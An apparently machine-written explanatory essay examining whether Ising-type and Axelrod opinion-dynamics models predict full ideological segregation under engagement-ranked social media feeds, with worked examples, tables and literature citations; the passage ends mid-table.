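# Do Ising-type opinion models predict that engagement-ranked feeds fully segregate platform users by ideology?

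## What would it mean for a platform's users to be fully segregated?

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's views change as they meet the views of others. Much of the physics research on it descends from the Ising model of magnets, in which each atom is a small arrow that tends to line up with its neighbours. In the opinion version, people replace the atoms and a yes-or-no opinion replaces the arrow, so each person tends to adopt the opinion of those around them. Some models of this kind end in universal agreement, while others end with camps that share no ties. People cite the second outcome as a reason to expect the same of social media, where software ranks most of what users see. In 1997, before such feeds existed, the political scientist Robert Axelrod guessed that online media would connect more people without giving them one shared culture, because people would choose what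 to expose themselves to, as Starnini, Baumann and colleagues recount in *Opinion dynamics* (2025).

Whether the models predict full segregation depends a good deal on what "full" means, and most of the terms used in this area are loosely defined.

### Opinions, ties and a rule for influence

Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, describe an opinion model as a graph (the people and the ties between them), a list of starting opinions, and an update function that calculates each person's next opinion from the current state of the network. In the simplest models, an opinion is a "spin" with two possible values, +1 and −1, which could stand for right and left. Two values represent political views only crudely. Starnini and colleagues note that surveys asking for political views on a scale from 0 to 10 often find five peaks, one in the middle, one at each end and two in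 between. But two values are enough to study who agrees with whom.

The models differ mostly in the update rule. In the voter model, a person copies the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. In majority models, the person adopts the opinion held by most of their neighbours. The Ising model adds energy for each tie between people who disagree, which makes arrangements with many such ties less likely. All of these rules tend to bring people's opinions closer to their neighbours', and the whole group can be called "Ising-type models". Many versions add noise, so people sometimes change their minds for reasons the rule leaves out.

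### Why friends agree

In real social networks, connected people tend to hold similar views. One explanation is influence, in which friends talk and one adopts the other's view. Another is homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. Both produce the same pattern of similarity between neighbours.

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, prove that, without strong assumptions, observational data cannot separate friends' influence on each other from the effects of traits that led them to become friends, unless researchers can measure the traits that drive either the friendships or the behaviour. They illustrate this with the old parental question about whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend did. If Ian jumps after Joey, Joey may have inspired him. Or they may have become friends through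 a love of roller-coasters, which came from an unrecorded taste for thrills that also leads both of them to jump. Or both may have jumped because the bridge was falling down. In the second case, Joey's past behaviour carries information about his taste for thrills, the friendship makes it likely that Ian shares that taste, and the taste predicts what Ian does next. Joey's behaviour yesterday therefore predicts Ian's behaviour today even if neither has any effect on the other.

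Simulations in *The "Unfriending" Problem* (2010) show that if people drop friends who differ from them, a standard method for analysing data collected over time can indicate influence where none exists. *Homophily-adjusted social influence estimation* (2024) points out that influence is even harder to estimate from a single snapshot of a network. Agreement among friends on a platform is therefore weak evidence of how its feed has affected them. An experiment that assigns exposure at random avoids this problem, and a platform is one of the few social settings where such an experiment is possible.

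### Ten people, three arrangements

An example network has ten people, A to J. A, B, C, D and E form a ring, each tied to the next, with an extra tie between A and C. F, G, H, I and J form a second ring in the same way, with an extra tie between F and H. Three more ties, A–F, C–H and E–J, join the rings, for a total of 15.

Three numbers describe the state of such a network. The magnetisation, m, is the average spin. It is +1 or −1 when everybody agrees and 0 when the two opinions are equally common. The density of unlike ties, ρ, is the share of ties that join people who disagree. The third is the number of connected components, which are separate groups of people who can all reach one another by following ties.

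| Arrangement | m | ρ | Connected components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus: all ten hold +1 | +1 | 0/15 = 0 | 1 |
| Opposed camps that touch: A–E hold +1, F–J hold −1 | 0 | 3/15 = 0.2 | 1 |
| Opposed camps with no tie between them | 0 | 0/15 = 0 | 2 |

The touching camps become separate when three people each replace one tie: A drops F for D, C drops H for E, and J drops E for G. Nobody changes opinion, and the number of ties stays at 15.

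Polarisation is the division of opinions into opposed camps, whatever the ties look like. Most researchers, according to Starnini and colleagues, agree on what its maximum is: two groups of equal size, each in internal agreement, as far apart as the scale allows. With only two possible opinions that simply means m = 0, so the touching camps and the separate camps are equally polarised. (Surveys also measure affective polarisation, the dislike that one party's supporters feel for the other's. A spin model has no quantity that corresponds to it.)

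Segregation is the concentration of ties among people who agree, and it comes in degrees. If five people hold each opinion, two people picked at random from the ten disagree with probability 5/9, or about 0.56. The touching camps have ρ = 0.2, well below that, so they are already quite segregated. Full segregation of ties means that both opinions survive and ρ = 0. The first condition excludes consensus, where ρ = 0 because everyone agrees.

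Counting components can't replace measuring ρ. Full segregation always splits a network into at least two components, but a network can also split in two with both opinions mixed together in each component. Starnini and colleagues use "network segregation" for something close to this, a network with clear clusters in which neighbours' opinions are uncorrelated, but that is not segregation by ideology.

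The word "full" does a lot of work once the update rule starts running. Under the voter rule, consensus and the separate camps are both absorbing states, configurations that the rule cannot leave, since no one has a neighbour with a different opinion to copy. In the touching camps about one update in six still changes somebody's mind. And if the separate camps kept just one of their old ties, say A–F, then ρ would be only 1/15, yet the voter model without noise would carry all ten people to consensus in the end. One tie is the difference between permanent division and eventual unanimity. (In a large population "eventual" can be a very long time.)

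### Ties and shown posts

Most platform users have more friends or followed accounts than they have time to read, so the feed selects which posts they see. A tie to a friend or followed account is "shown" if the feed delivers posts along it in a given period. The other ties still exist but carry no influence.

If everyone in the example of the camps that touch posts once a day and each feed has room for two posts, software that picks two friends at random for each person delivers 20 posts a day. On average, 3.3 of them, or one in six, cross between the camps. Everyone in this network has at least two friends who agree with them, so the software could instead fill all ten feeds with posts from those friends. None of the 20 posts would then cross between the camps, although all 15 ties would remain and ρ would still be 0.2.

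Shown posts are fully segregated when both opinions survive and the feed shows no posts from people who hold one opinion to people who hold the other, even if follow ties still connect them. If influence travels only through the feed, opinions are then as unable to change as they would be in separate camps. Changing the ranking would let them change again immediately, which is not true when the ties are gone. Conversely, a feed that includes posts from strangers can carry posts between camps that have no ties. A researcher who has data only on who follows whom, or only on what people saw, can therefore reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

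### How an engagement-ranked feed works

An engagement-ranked feed orders posts by the predicted chance that the user will click, reply, share or keep watching. X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its "For You" feed. The description below relies on the documentation released with the May version (X, 2026).

When a user opens the app, the software looks up whom they follow and what they recently liked, replied to and shared. It then gathers candidate posts, taking recent ones from followed accounts and searching the rest of the platform for ones similar to the user's past interests. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked or muted accounts.

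Next comes prediction. A neural network estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that this user will take each of 15 actions. Liking, replying, reposting and lingering are on the list, and so are tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. The score of a post is a weighted sum,

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action),

with positive weights for actions such as likes and shares and negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports. After marking down repeated posts by the same author and adjusting the scores of posts from strangers, the software sorts the candidates and serves the top ones.

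No term in that sum refers to politics. If the feed sorts people by ideology, it must do so through the predictions, because someone who has liked posts from one side gets a higher predicted chance of liking the next one. The weights also matter, and they change. In October 2026, Musk announced that X would stop relying primarily on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. In December, Peter Mick, a user who goes through each release of the code, still found a weighted sum. By his reading in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a like counted for 0.708 and "not interested" for −55.72. If that is right, one extra percentage point on the predicted chance of "not interested" cancels nearly 79 points on the chance of a like, so avoiding posts a user would reject matters at least as much to the ranking as finding posts they would like.

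In the last steps, the platform logs the user's reactions and uses them to train the next version of the model. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) treats this feedback loop as the source of most problems with such systems. On X, the user's recent actions also affect the feed sooner, because they are an input to the next prediction. One flaw in the data seems especially relevant to segregation. People can react only to posts they see, so a user may have no logged clicks on opposing posts either because they dislike such posts or because the feed never showed them any.

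Recommending a post changes what a user sees that day, whereas recommending an account adds a lasting tie if the user accepts. X's feed does some of both, since it can include "who to follow" suggestions, and "follow the author" is one of the 15 actions that the model predicts.

In the ten-person network, account suggestions alone cannot fully segregate the touching camps. If the platform suggests only like-minded accounts and everybody accepts every suggestion, the camps fill up with internal ties, 20 in all, and ρ falls from 3/15 to 3/23, or about 0.13. It can't fall further because new ties dilute the old unlike ones without removing them. Full segregation of ties also requires people to drop their ties to opponents or change their minds.

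### The hypothesis as a chain

The claim that engagement-ranked feeds fully segregate users by ideology is really three claims in a row:

1. Ranking by predicted engagement favours posts that the user agrees with.
2. Seeing mostly agreement changes people's opinions, or changes which ties they keep and add.
3. The process continues until no tie, or no shown post, crosses between the camps.

Keijzer and Mäs (2022), in *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization*, examine a closely related claim, which they call the "personalization-polarization hypothesis". It predicts polarisation, which is a weaker outcome than full segregation because opinions can polarise while many ties still connect users with opposing views.

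The whole chain holds in a simple model by De Pasquale and colleagues, which gives each user an opinion x between 0 and 1. The feed shows content at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else, and each item moves the user a fraction α of the way towards it. With α = 0.1, two users who start at 0.51 and 0.49 reach about 0.83 and 0.17 after ten items and keep moving towards 1 and 0. Users in this model don't interact, so the feed alone drives them apart. But the model assumes the first claim rather than testing it, as De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge, and people also engage with posts that offend or enrage them. If anger draws enough replies, ranking for engagement could bring opponents' posts into the feed.

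The second claim depends on the influence rule. In an Ising-type model, a person who copies neighbours and sees only those who agree keeps the same opinion. Such exposure can preserve a disagreement that contact would have reduced, but it cannot drive people further apart. For agreement alone to move people, a model needs a rule under which hearing your own side makes you more extreme, and a two-valued spin cannot represent degrees of extremity. Keijzer and Mäs compare two families of models with graded opinions. In reinforcement models, like-minded people give each other new arguments and become more extreme, so personalisation raises polarisation. In rejection models, people move away from views far from their own, so personalisation lowers polarisation by keeping opponents from seeing each other's views. Keijzer and Mäs judged the evidence too limited to choose between the two. The other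 version of the claim, in which people change their ties but keep their opinions, needs neither rule.

The third claim needs care because a process can start and then stall. When De Pasquale and colleagues replace one recommendation in five with a random one, opinions in their model hover short of the extremes and the gap between the groups is smaller. Keijzer and Mäs warn against the opposite mistake of concluding from a small measured effect that the feed is harmless. In the models they review, homophily has a nonlinear effect on polarisation, so a slight increase in homophily could matter little at one level and polarise the whole population at another.

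## What does the Ising model predict when ties are fixed?

A connected network can't fully segregate if users can't add or drop ties, because full segregation would split it into separate components. As long as both opinions survive, at least one tie connects users who disagree. This argument doesn't apply when users can also change their ties, a case covered in a later section. With fixed ties, the Ising model is still useful for predicting whether both opinions survive and how few ties between users who disagree can remain.

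### The energy function

Wilhelm Lenz proposed the model in 1920 and his student Ernst Ising solved the simplest case in 1925, both with magnets in mind, as Mullick and Sen (2025) recount in *Sociophysics models inspired by the Ising model*. In 1982 Galam, Gefen and Shapir, in *Sociophysics*, used it to describe a strike. Serge Galam later worked with the social psychologist Serge Moscovici on a version that gives each person a bias of their own. Galam's 2008 review, also titled *Sociophysics*, sets out its energy function, which in slightly simplified notation is

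E = −Σ J_ij s_i s_j − Σ h_i s_i − H Σ s_i.

The first sum runs over ties and the other two run over people. Each s is a person's spin. The coupling J_ij is the strength of the influence between persons i and j, which is the same in both directions. The personal field h_i is person i's own leaning, positive towards +1 and negative towards −1. The common field H pushes everyone the same way. In *Statistical physics of social dynamics*, Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto (2007) interpret it as propaganda or the pull of a cultural majority.

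A tie between people who agree (a like tie) adds −J to the energy, and a tie between people who disagree (an unlike tie) adds +J, so replacing a like tie with an unlike one raises the energy by 2J. When all couplings are equal and there are no fields, the energy of a fixed network depends only on its number of unlike ties. In the ten-person network, which has 15 ties, consensus has energy −15J. The touching camps have 12 like ties and 3 unlike ones, which gives −9J.

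### One update step

The energy function ranks arrangements but doesn't say how people move between them. Roy Glauber supplied a rule for that in 1963. Pick a person at random, work out how much the energy would change if they switched opinion (ΔE), and let them switch with probability

1 / (1 + e^(βΔE)).

Here β is 1/T, the inverse of the temperature, so a high β means little noise.

Suppose we pick A in the touching camps. A has three friends who agree (B, C and E) and one who doesn't (F). Switching would create three unlike ties and remove one, so ΔE = 4J. If βJ = 0.5, A switches with probability 1/(1 + e²), about 12%. With extreme noise the probability rises to 50%, and with no noise it falls to zero.

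In the voter model, A would copy F one time in four, no matter how many of A's other friends disagreed with F. Under Glauber's rule without noise, people never go against a majority of their friends. Everyone in the touching camps has a majority of like-minded friends, so nobody changes opinion and ρ stays at 0.2. Under the voter model, all ten people would eventually agree.

A little noise eventually undoes this split. E is the member of the first camp most likely to switch, because two of E's friends agree with E and one disagrees. If E switches, D and A each have as many friends on one side as on the other, so they can follow without raising the energy. Most of C's friends then disagree with C, and once C switches, the same is true of B. E will usually switch back, but eventually the whole camp will change sides.

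### The mean-field threshold

We can track ten people's opinions by hand, but for a large population, physicists start with the mean-field approximation. It replaces the opinions of a person's friends with the average opinion of everybody.

Add up the pushes on one person and call the total b. For someone with z ties of equal strength and no field, b is J times the sum of their friends' spins. Under Glauber's rule the person holds +1 after an update with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2βb)), whichever opinion they held before. Their average spin is therefore tanh(βb), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1. Now put the population average m in place of each friend's spin, so that b = Jzm. The person's own average is then tanh(βJzm). Since this person is typical, that average must also equal m:

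m = tanh(βJzm).

One solution is always m = 0, an even split. Near zero, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, so a small lead m becomes roughly βJz × m after everyone has updated. If βJz is below the threshold of 1, the lead shrinks toward zero. If it is above 1, the lead grows until the tanh curve flattens, and the population settles at one of two new solutions, +m or −m.

If βJz = 1.5 and the population starts with a 55% to 45% split, m starts at 0.1, rises to about 0.15, 0.22 and 0.32 over the next three steps, and levels off at 0.86. The share holding the majority opinion is (1 + m)/2, so it levels off at about 93%. The approximation treats friends' opinions as independent draws, so the density of unlike ties is (1 − m²)/2.

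| βJz | m (size) | Share holding the majority opinion | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.50 | 75% | 0.37 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 93% | 0.13 |
| 3.0 | 0.995 | 99.7% | 0.005 |

In every row, the basic model gives either disorder or (near) consensus, not two separate camps. Below the threshold, both opinions are common, but friends disagree as often as strangers do. Above it, one opinion dominates. Noise pushes some people away from the majority view, but they soon return to it while others take their place.

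In this field, "polarisation" can mean that opinion has tipped to one side, which is close to the opposite of two opposed camps. *Interdependent binary choices under social influence* (2012) calls the regime above the threshold "polarised", and Galam uses "polarisation" for a group that agrees on an extreme choice. Searching physics papers for evidence of polarisation can therefore easily turn up results about consensus.

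Michard and Bouchaud, in *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, justify replacing friends with the population average by noting that nobody has to consult everyone else if the average is public, as it is when newspapers print polls. If influence travels only along ties, the threshold depends on the network. On a line of people, any noise prevents lasting order. On a square grid, where z = 4, Lars Onsager's exact solution of 1944 puts the threshold at βJz ≈ 1.76, so the worked case of 1.5 would be disordered. Order is easier to sustain when some people have many more ties than others. According to *Conviction versus Conformity in a Random-Field Ising Electorate* (2026), the threshold depends on the mean of the squared number of ties divided by the mean number. If half the population has 2 ties and half has 18, the mean is 10 but that ratio is 16.4, so a majority can persist through considerably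 more noise than if everyone had 10.

### Camps that freeze in place

Two camps can coexist on a grid if there is no noise. When opinions start out random, patches of agreement soon form. The patches then grow as their borders straighten, because a person on a bulge has more friends on the other side. Usually one opinion takes over the whole grid, but sometimes the grid ends up with two broad stripes, one of each opinion, separated by a straight border. Anyone on that border has three friends who agree and one who doesn't, so nobody switches. *Novel Dynamical Phenomena in Magnetic systems* (2016) explains that a stripe one person wide would not last, because everyone in it has two friends with each opinion and a coin toss decides whether they switch.

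Early simulations in *Fate of Zero-Temperature Ising Ferromagnets* ended in stripes about a quarter of the time. Barros, Krapivsky and Redner (2009), in *Freezing into Stripe States in Two-Dimensional Ferromagnets*, later derived higher probabilities of 35.6% on a square grid with ordinary edges and 33.9% on one whose opposite edges join up. Their simulations, with 20,000 runs for each shape of grid, agreed with the theory. The outcome depends on whether a patch stretches across the grid very early in only one direction, which leads to a stripe, or in both, which leads to consensus. After 200 rounds of updates, the pattern already had its final layout in more than 99.8% of runs.

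A striped population is almost, but not fully, segregated. On a 1,000 by 1,000 grid with joined edges, a million people have 2 million ties in total. Two borders separate the stripes, each with 1,000 unlike ties, so ρ = 0.001. Only 4,000 people have a friend who disagrees with them. The other 996,000 have only like-minded friends, as they would under full segregation.

This result holds only under narrow conditions, though. Opinions must start almost evenly balanced, since in *Freezing in Ising Ferromagnets* a starting majority always wins on a large enough grid. There must also be no noise; with even a little, Barros and colleagues expect the stripes to last a very long time and then disappear. The outcome also depends heavily on the shape of the network. A line of people always reaches consensus, but a three-dimensional grid almost never does, and some people on it keep switching forever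 because their friends are evenly split. Random networks can also get stuck short of consensus when people have too few ties, and *Conviction versus Conformity* notes that the number of ties needed grows with the population.

Real social networks resemble dense communities with some ties between them more than they resemble grids. In *Ising model on clustered networks*, Baldassarri, Gallo and colleagues (2022) analyse an extreme case with two communities of n people, where everyone knows everyone in their own community and exactly one person in the other. If people prefer to agree with their contact in the other community, even weakly, consensus has the lowest energy. But two communities that hold opposite opinions can stay that way for a very long time when noise is low, because reaching consensus requires about half of one community to change opinion against the pressure of the rest. The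 energy barrier grows roughly with n², and the expected wait grows exponentially with the barrier. With n = 100, there are 10,000 ties. When the communities hold opposite opinions, only the 100 ties between them are unlike, so ρ = 0.01. If people instead prefer to disagree with their contact in the other community, the opposed camps have the lowest energy, and the unlike ties hold them in place.

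### People with opposed leanings

Personal fields can sustain both opinions even without low noise. Galam, in *Rational Group Decision Making*, found that competing individual biases produce compromise and weaken a group's tendency to settle on one choice. In the review by Castellano and colleagues, the strength of the fields determines whether the population reaches consensus or both opinions coexist.

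The mean-field equation shows how. Let half the population lean towards +1 with field h and half towards −1 with the same strength, and let everybody mix freely. An even split is stable if

βJz × (1 − tanh²(βh)) < 1.

With βJz = 1.5, the split along group lines holds once βh is above about 0.66. Below that, influence overwhelms the leanings and a majority forms. At βh = 1, 88% of each group has the opinion it leans towards, but half of all ties still connect people with opposite opinions because ties are independent of group.

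If 90% of each person's ties stay within their own group, friends reinforce each person's leaning, and the share who follow it rises from 88% to about 99%. The density of unlike ties, ρ, drops to 0.12, slightly more than the 10% of ties that cross between groups. Stronger leanings or more influence could lower ρ to 0.10 but no further. *Voter-like dynamics with conflicting preferences on modular networks* (2023) studies the same combination of opposed preferences and grouped ties under a voter-like rule, and treats a preference as the counterpart of a personal field. A feed could also act as such a field if it gave each user a steady push towards one side. The later section on feeds that select friends' posts returns to this possibility.

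### Do friends echo a person's own leaning?

*Echo chambers in the Ising model and implications on the mean magnetization* (Baravi, Feinerman and Raz, 2022) proved that the Ising model does not contain the echo chamber effect people commonly imagine. In that effect, a person who leans one way draws their friends the same way, then hears their own view back and leans harder.

They define an echo narrowly. An echo would occur if connecting someone to a "neutral" network changed how strongly they respond to their own personal field. A network is neutral for a person if it wouldn't tilt their opinion if they had no personal field.

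In their two-person example, person 1 has a field of 1, person 2 has none, and J and β are both 1. Alone, person 1 has an average spin of tanh(1), or about 0.76. Once the two are tied, their averages can be calculated from the frequency of each arrangement, which under Glauber's rule is proportional to e^(−βE) in the long run.

| Person 1 | Person 2 | Energy | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
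| +1 | +1 | −2 | 7.39 | 0.776 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.105 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.105 |
| −1 | +1 | +2 | 0.14 | 0.014 |

Person 2 now averages 0.58, having picked up the leaning from person 1. Person 1 still averages 0.76. If person 2's opinion were fixed at 0.58, person 1's average would have risen to 0.92.

The difference arises because person 2's opinion fluctuates. Person 2 holds +1 for 79% of the time, which raises person 1's average from 0.76 to 0.96. For the other 21%, person 2 holds −1, which cancels the field and lowers person 1's average to zero. The gain is smaller than the loss because someone who already leans strongly has little room to lean further, but it occurs more often. Weighted by time, the gain (0.79 × 0.20) and the loss (0.21 × 0.76) are both about 0.16, so they cancel out.

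In any Ising network, the odds that a person holds +1 rather than −1 are e^(2βh) multiplied by a factor that depends on the other people's fields and all the couplings, but not on the person's own field h. This factor is 1 in a neutral network, and in any other network it multiplies the person's odds by the same amount however strong their own leaning is.

So the proof doesn't rule out reinforcement among like-minded friends. In the grouped population above, friends raised agreement from 88% to 99% because they had leanings of their own. The model excludes only the loop in which one person's leaning returns to them amplified. Ties can also amplify a push on everybody at once. In the mean-field model at βJz = 0.8, a weak common field moves average opinion five times as far as it would move isolated people.

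The exact cancellation also depends on having only two opinions. Baravi and colleagues show that it fails in the Blume-Capel model, where a spin can also be 0, which might stand for "undecided". With the same field and coupling as before, their formulas give person 1 an average of 0.58 alone and 0.62 when tied to a neutral friend. The tie makes 0 less likely, so person 1's leaning has more effect on the average. In several models whose spins are directions (XY, Heisenberg and vector Potts), an echo can appear, but only if other people have fields too.

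The proof has another gap, which matters for platforms because they are large. It averages over every arrangement, including those with +1 and −1 majorities. But a very large population above the mean-field threshold keeps the same majority practically forever, so the average does not describe what a person would experience. Baravi and colleagues leave open what happens to the echo in that case.

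### What temperature and coupling stand for

Unlike atoms, opinions have no temperature that a thermometer can measure, and researchers disagree about what should take its place. *Temperature-Noise Interplay in a Coupled Model of Opinion Dynamics* (2025) calls social temperature "elusive" and finds that other researchers equate it with uncertainty, attention, noise and randomness. Baldassarri and colleagues use the term for all the more or less random events that affect opinions but aren't included in the model. Kułakowski (2008), in *A note on temperature without energy*, acknowledges that social science has no direct equivalent of energy and proposes defining temperature as the rate at which people change at random.

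Kułakowski's reading seems the easiest to defend, partly because temperature enters the update rule only through the products βJ and βh, so doubling the noise has the same effect as halving everyone's influence and leanings. The product βJ also describes how strongly one friend affects a person. When that friend switches from −1 to +1, the odds that the person holds +1 rise by a factor of e^(4βJ), or 7.4 at βJ = 0.5. A survey or an experiment could in principle measure this effect, but estimating it from observational data is harder. In *Inferring the microscopic mechanisms of opinion dynamics using a kinetic Ising model*, Achitouv, Chavalarias and Lahoche (2026) interpreted the coupling as social influence in a year of Twitter data, and found that they overestimated it when they ignored people's tendency to keep the opinion they had.

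Critics also object that people are far more complex than atoms and that society depends on too many factors. Galam, Gefen and Shapir already answered this objection by appealing to universality, and Castellano and colleagues repeat their answer. Near a phase transition, very different materials behave alike because only a few general features, such as symmetry, matter. The hope is that crowds work the same way. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that influence competes with noise and that a threshold separates the two regimes, but a weaker defence of predictions about camps, which depend on the details that universality sets aside. For example, adding a third opinion to the model brings back echo chambers, and the model can freeze on a grid but not on a line.

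Castellano and colleagues wrote that researchers had justified many of these models with "vague plausibility arguments" and had rarely tested them against data. They also note that influence between two people is usually stronger in one direction, while the energy function requires J_ij to equal J_ji. That assumption is false on a platform where a celebrity has a million followers and follows forty accounts. Glauber's rule can still run with one-way influence, by comparing each person with the accounts they follow, but there is then generally no energy function, so results that rely on one, including the proof about echoes, no longer apply.

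## What does Axelrod's model of culture predict?

In an Ising-type model, neighbours with opposite opinions keep influencing each other, and a little noise can eventually let one opinion take over. In Robert Axelrod's 1997 model, people have several traits, and two neighbours who have none in common stop influencing each other. Divisions can then become permanent, even though every interaction makes two people more alike.

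### One interaction

In *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1997) uses "culture" to mean anything people pick up from each other, such as language, beliefs or style of dress. Each person in the model has F features, and each feature takes one of q possible traits. With F = 5 and q = 10, a five-digit number describes a person completely. The initial traits are random.

At each step, the model picks a person and one of their neighbours. The two interact with probability equal to the share of features on which they match. If they do, the first person copies the neighbour's trait on one feature where they differ.

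In Axelrod's example, a person with culture 82330 meets a neighbour with 67730. They match on the last two of five features, so they have a 40% chance of interacting. If they interact and the person copies the neighbour's first feature, the person becomes 62330, and their chance of interacting at the next meeting rises to 60%. If no one else influenced either of them, the two would become identical after about 5.4 meetings on average (1/0.4 + 1/0.6 + 1/0.8).

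But the interaction that made these two people more alike also left one of them with nothing in common with another neighbour. In Axelrod's starting grid, the neighbour to the west has culture 87254. Before the interaction, that neighbour and the person who changed shared only one trait, the leading 8. Now they share none, so they can't interact unless someone else changes one of them first.

### Where the process stops

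Castellano, Marsili and Vespignani, in *Nonequilibrium phase transition in a model for social influence* (2000), define a tie as active if the two people match on some features but not all. Only active ties can change anybody, because identical neighbours have nothing to copy and neighbours who share nothing never interact. The model therefore reaches an absorbing state, where no further change is possible, when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different. *Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture*, an online analysis of the model, adds that the model can reach at least one of these states from any arrangement, so every run on a finite network ends in one.

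Unlike borders in the Ising model, these borders stop people on either side from influencing each other. A person in Axelrod's model who shares nothing with any of their four neighbours can therefore stay different forever, while a lone dissenter on an Ising grid would adopt the neighbours' opinion at once.

However, the ties across a border still exist. If 100 people are all tied to each other and split into two equal camps with nothing in common, 2,500 of their 4,950 ties cross between the camps. ρ is then about 0.51, no lower than if people had chosen friends at random. The ties are not segregated, yet no influence passes between the camps. The cross-camp ties resemble ties that a feed never shows, except that the users do the filtering themselves.

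The smallest versions of the model show how it relates to models with two opinions. With only one feature, nobody ever changes, because two people either match completely or not at all. With several features but only two traits for each, anyone who shares nothing with you must be your exact opposite, so at most two cultures can survive. With two features and two traits for each, the model contains a voter model, which Lanchier (2012) uses in *The Axelrod Model for the Dissemination of Culture Revisited*. Cultures 11 and 22 form one group, and 12 and 21 form the other. Neighbours from different groups always match on exactly one feature, so if they interact, one becomes identical to the other and joins that person's group. Neighbours from the same group never change each other. Group membership therefore spreads as an opinion does in the voter model, and Lanchier proves that on an endless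 line of people, regions with a single culture keep growing.

### From one culture to many

Axelrod ran the model on a 10 by 10 grid, ten times for each setting, and counted the regions of identical people at the end of each run. The table lists some of his averages alongside the chance that two people share at least one trait at the start, which is 1 − (1 − 1/q)^F.

| Features (F) | Traits per feature (q) | Chance of sharing a trait | Average number of regions |
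|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 67% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 41% | 3.2 |
| 5 | 15 | 29% | 20.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 65% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 15 | 50% | 1.4 |
| 15 | 15 | 64% | 1.2 |

The number of regions increases with the number of traits per feature but decreases with the number of features. The second result surprised Axelrod, but it occurs because each additional feature gives two strangers another chance to share a trait. Pinto and Balenzuela (2020), in *Erdős-Rényi phase transition in the Axelrod model on complete graphs*, found that the probability of sharing a trait accounts for much of the model's behaviour. When they plotted the size of the largest group that formed on a grid against this probability, the curves for different numbers of features coincided.

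On larger grids the change from one culture to many is abrupt. Castellano, Marsili and Vespignani simulated grids of up to 150 by 150 people. With ten features, one culture covers nearly the whole grid until q reaches about 300. Beyond that, its share suddenly collapses and the population freezes into many small regions. (With two features, the share declines smoothly to zero instead.)

In other simulations with ten features, the threshold is 50 or 60. The results are broadly consistent, because the simulations assign traits differently. Castellano, Marsili and Vespignani drew traits from a Poisson distribution, in which values near the average are much more common than the rest. With an average of 300, two people match on a given feature about once in 61 tries, as they would with 61 equally likely traits.

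On one side of this transition nearly everyone shares a culture, and on the other the population is split into many cultures, so neither side has two opposing camps. Even when only a few regions survive, one tends to be much larger than the rest. In the run that Axelrod describes in detail, three regions survived, but one of them had 95 of the 100 sites. As in the Ising literature, "polarized" can mean near-consensus here. Castellano, Marsili and Vespignani use it for the phase with one dominant culture, although Axelrod measures "polarization" by the number of surviving regions.

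Larger populations and wider contact both favour a single culture, which seems to make the model awkward to apply to a platform. With five features and 15 traits, the number of regions peaked at about 23 on a 12 by 12 grid and fell to about two on a 100 by 100 grid. Large populations take longer to settle, so a trait from elsewhere has more time to reach a border and give the two sides something in common. In the one relevant dataset Axelrod could find, however, larger islands in the Solomons had more languages. When he increased the number of neighbours in the model from four to eight and then to twelve, the average number of regions across all his settings fell from 3.4 to 2.5 and then 1.5. He concluded that random long-distance contact would destroy the diversity that local contact sustains. But people in the 1997 model can't choose their contacts, whereas his guess about online media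 assumed they would.

Pinto and Balenzuela's results show that if everyone can interact with everyone and the number of features is large, the population fragments only when each person starts with fewer than about one compatible partner. For 1,024 people with 100 features, fragmentation requires around 100,000 possible traits per feature.

### What a little random change does

In the model so far, people change only by copying others. Axelrod suspected that spontaneous changes, which he called cultural drift, would matter, but he found their effects too complicated to describe. Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues worked out these effects in *Global culture* (2003), and their result is the main objection to the model as an explanation of lasting divisions.

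They first let a population freeze, then changed one trait of one person at random, let the population settle again, and repeated the cycle. On a 100 by 100 grid with ten features and 60 traits, the largest region usually grew in each cycle, until one culture covered the whole grid. A random change can give neighbors from different cultures a trait in common, which lets them interact again and may lead them to copy the rest. Frozen diversity is therefore metastable, meaning that it lasts only until something disturbs it.

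When random changes happen continually, the threshold in q disappears. The outcome then depends on whether the population has time to absorb one change before the next arrives. Klemm and colleagues estimate that absorbing a change takes about N ln N steps in a population of N people, where a step is one meeting between two neighbours. If random changes are rarer than one per N ln N steps, the population ends up with a single culture, which slowly drifts. If they are more frequent, new traits accumulate faster than copying can remove them.

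For 2,500 people, the dividing line is one random change in about 20,000 steps. For a million people, it is one in about 14 million steps. If each person gets one turn per round, that is one random change in the whole population every 14 rounds, and real people surely change their minds more often than that. A large population should therefore stay diverse, as Castellano and colleagues note in their 2007 review. But *Binary and Multivariate Stochastic Models of Consensus Formation* stresses that this diversity keeps changing, with no frozen regions. The model does not produce permanent camps on either side of the dividing line.

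Klemm and colleagues also tried a version without homophily, in which people copy a neighbour however little they have in common, and the largest region responded to noise in the same way. With noise, the assumption that distinguishes Axelrod's model from simpler copying models hardly affects this result. The type of noise does matter. When Klemm and colleagues replaced all of a person's traits at once, diversity survived as long as q was high enough, presumably because someone with entirely new traits is less likely to connect differing neighbours than someone with one new trait.

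### Letting people replace their ties

Klemm's argument depends on ties across a border staying in place, so that neighbours who share nothing can later come to share a trait by chance. In *Homophily, Cultural Drift and the Co-Evolution of Cultural Groups* (2007), Centola, González-Avella and colleagues added a rule that removes these ties. A person who meets a neighbour with whom they share nothing drops that tie and forms a new one with someone picked at random.

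The outcomes below are for 10,000 people with ten features and no noise. The boundaries are approximate.

| Traits per feature (q) | Chance that two strangers share a trait | Fixed ties | Replaceable ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | Over 15% | One culture | One culture |
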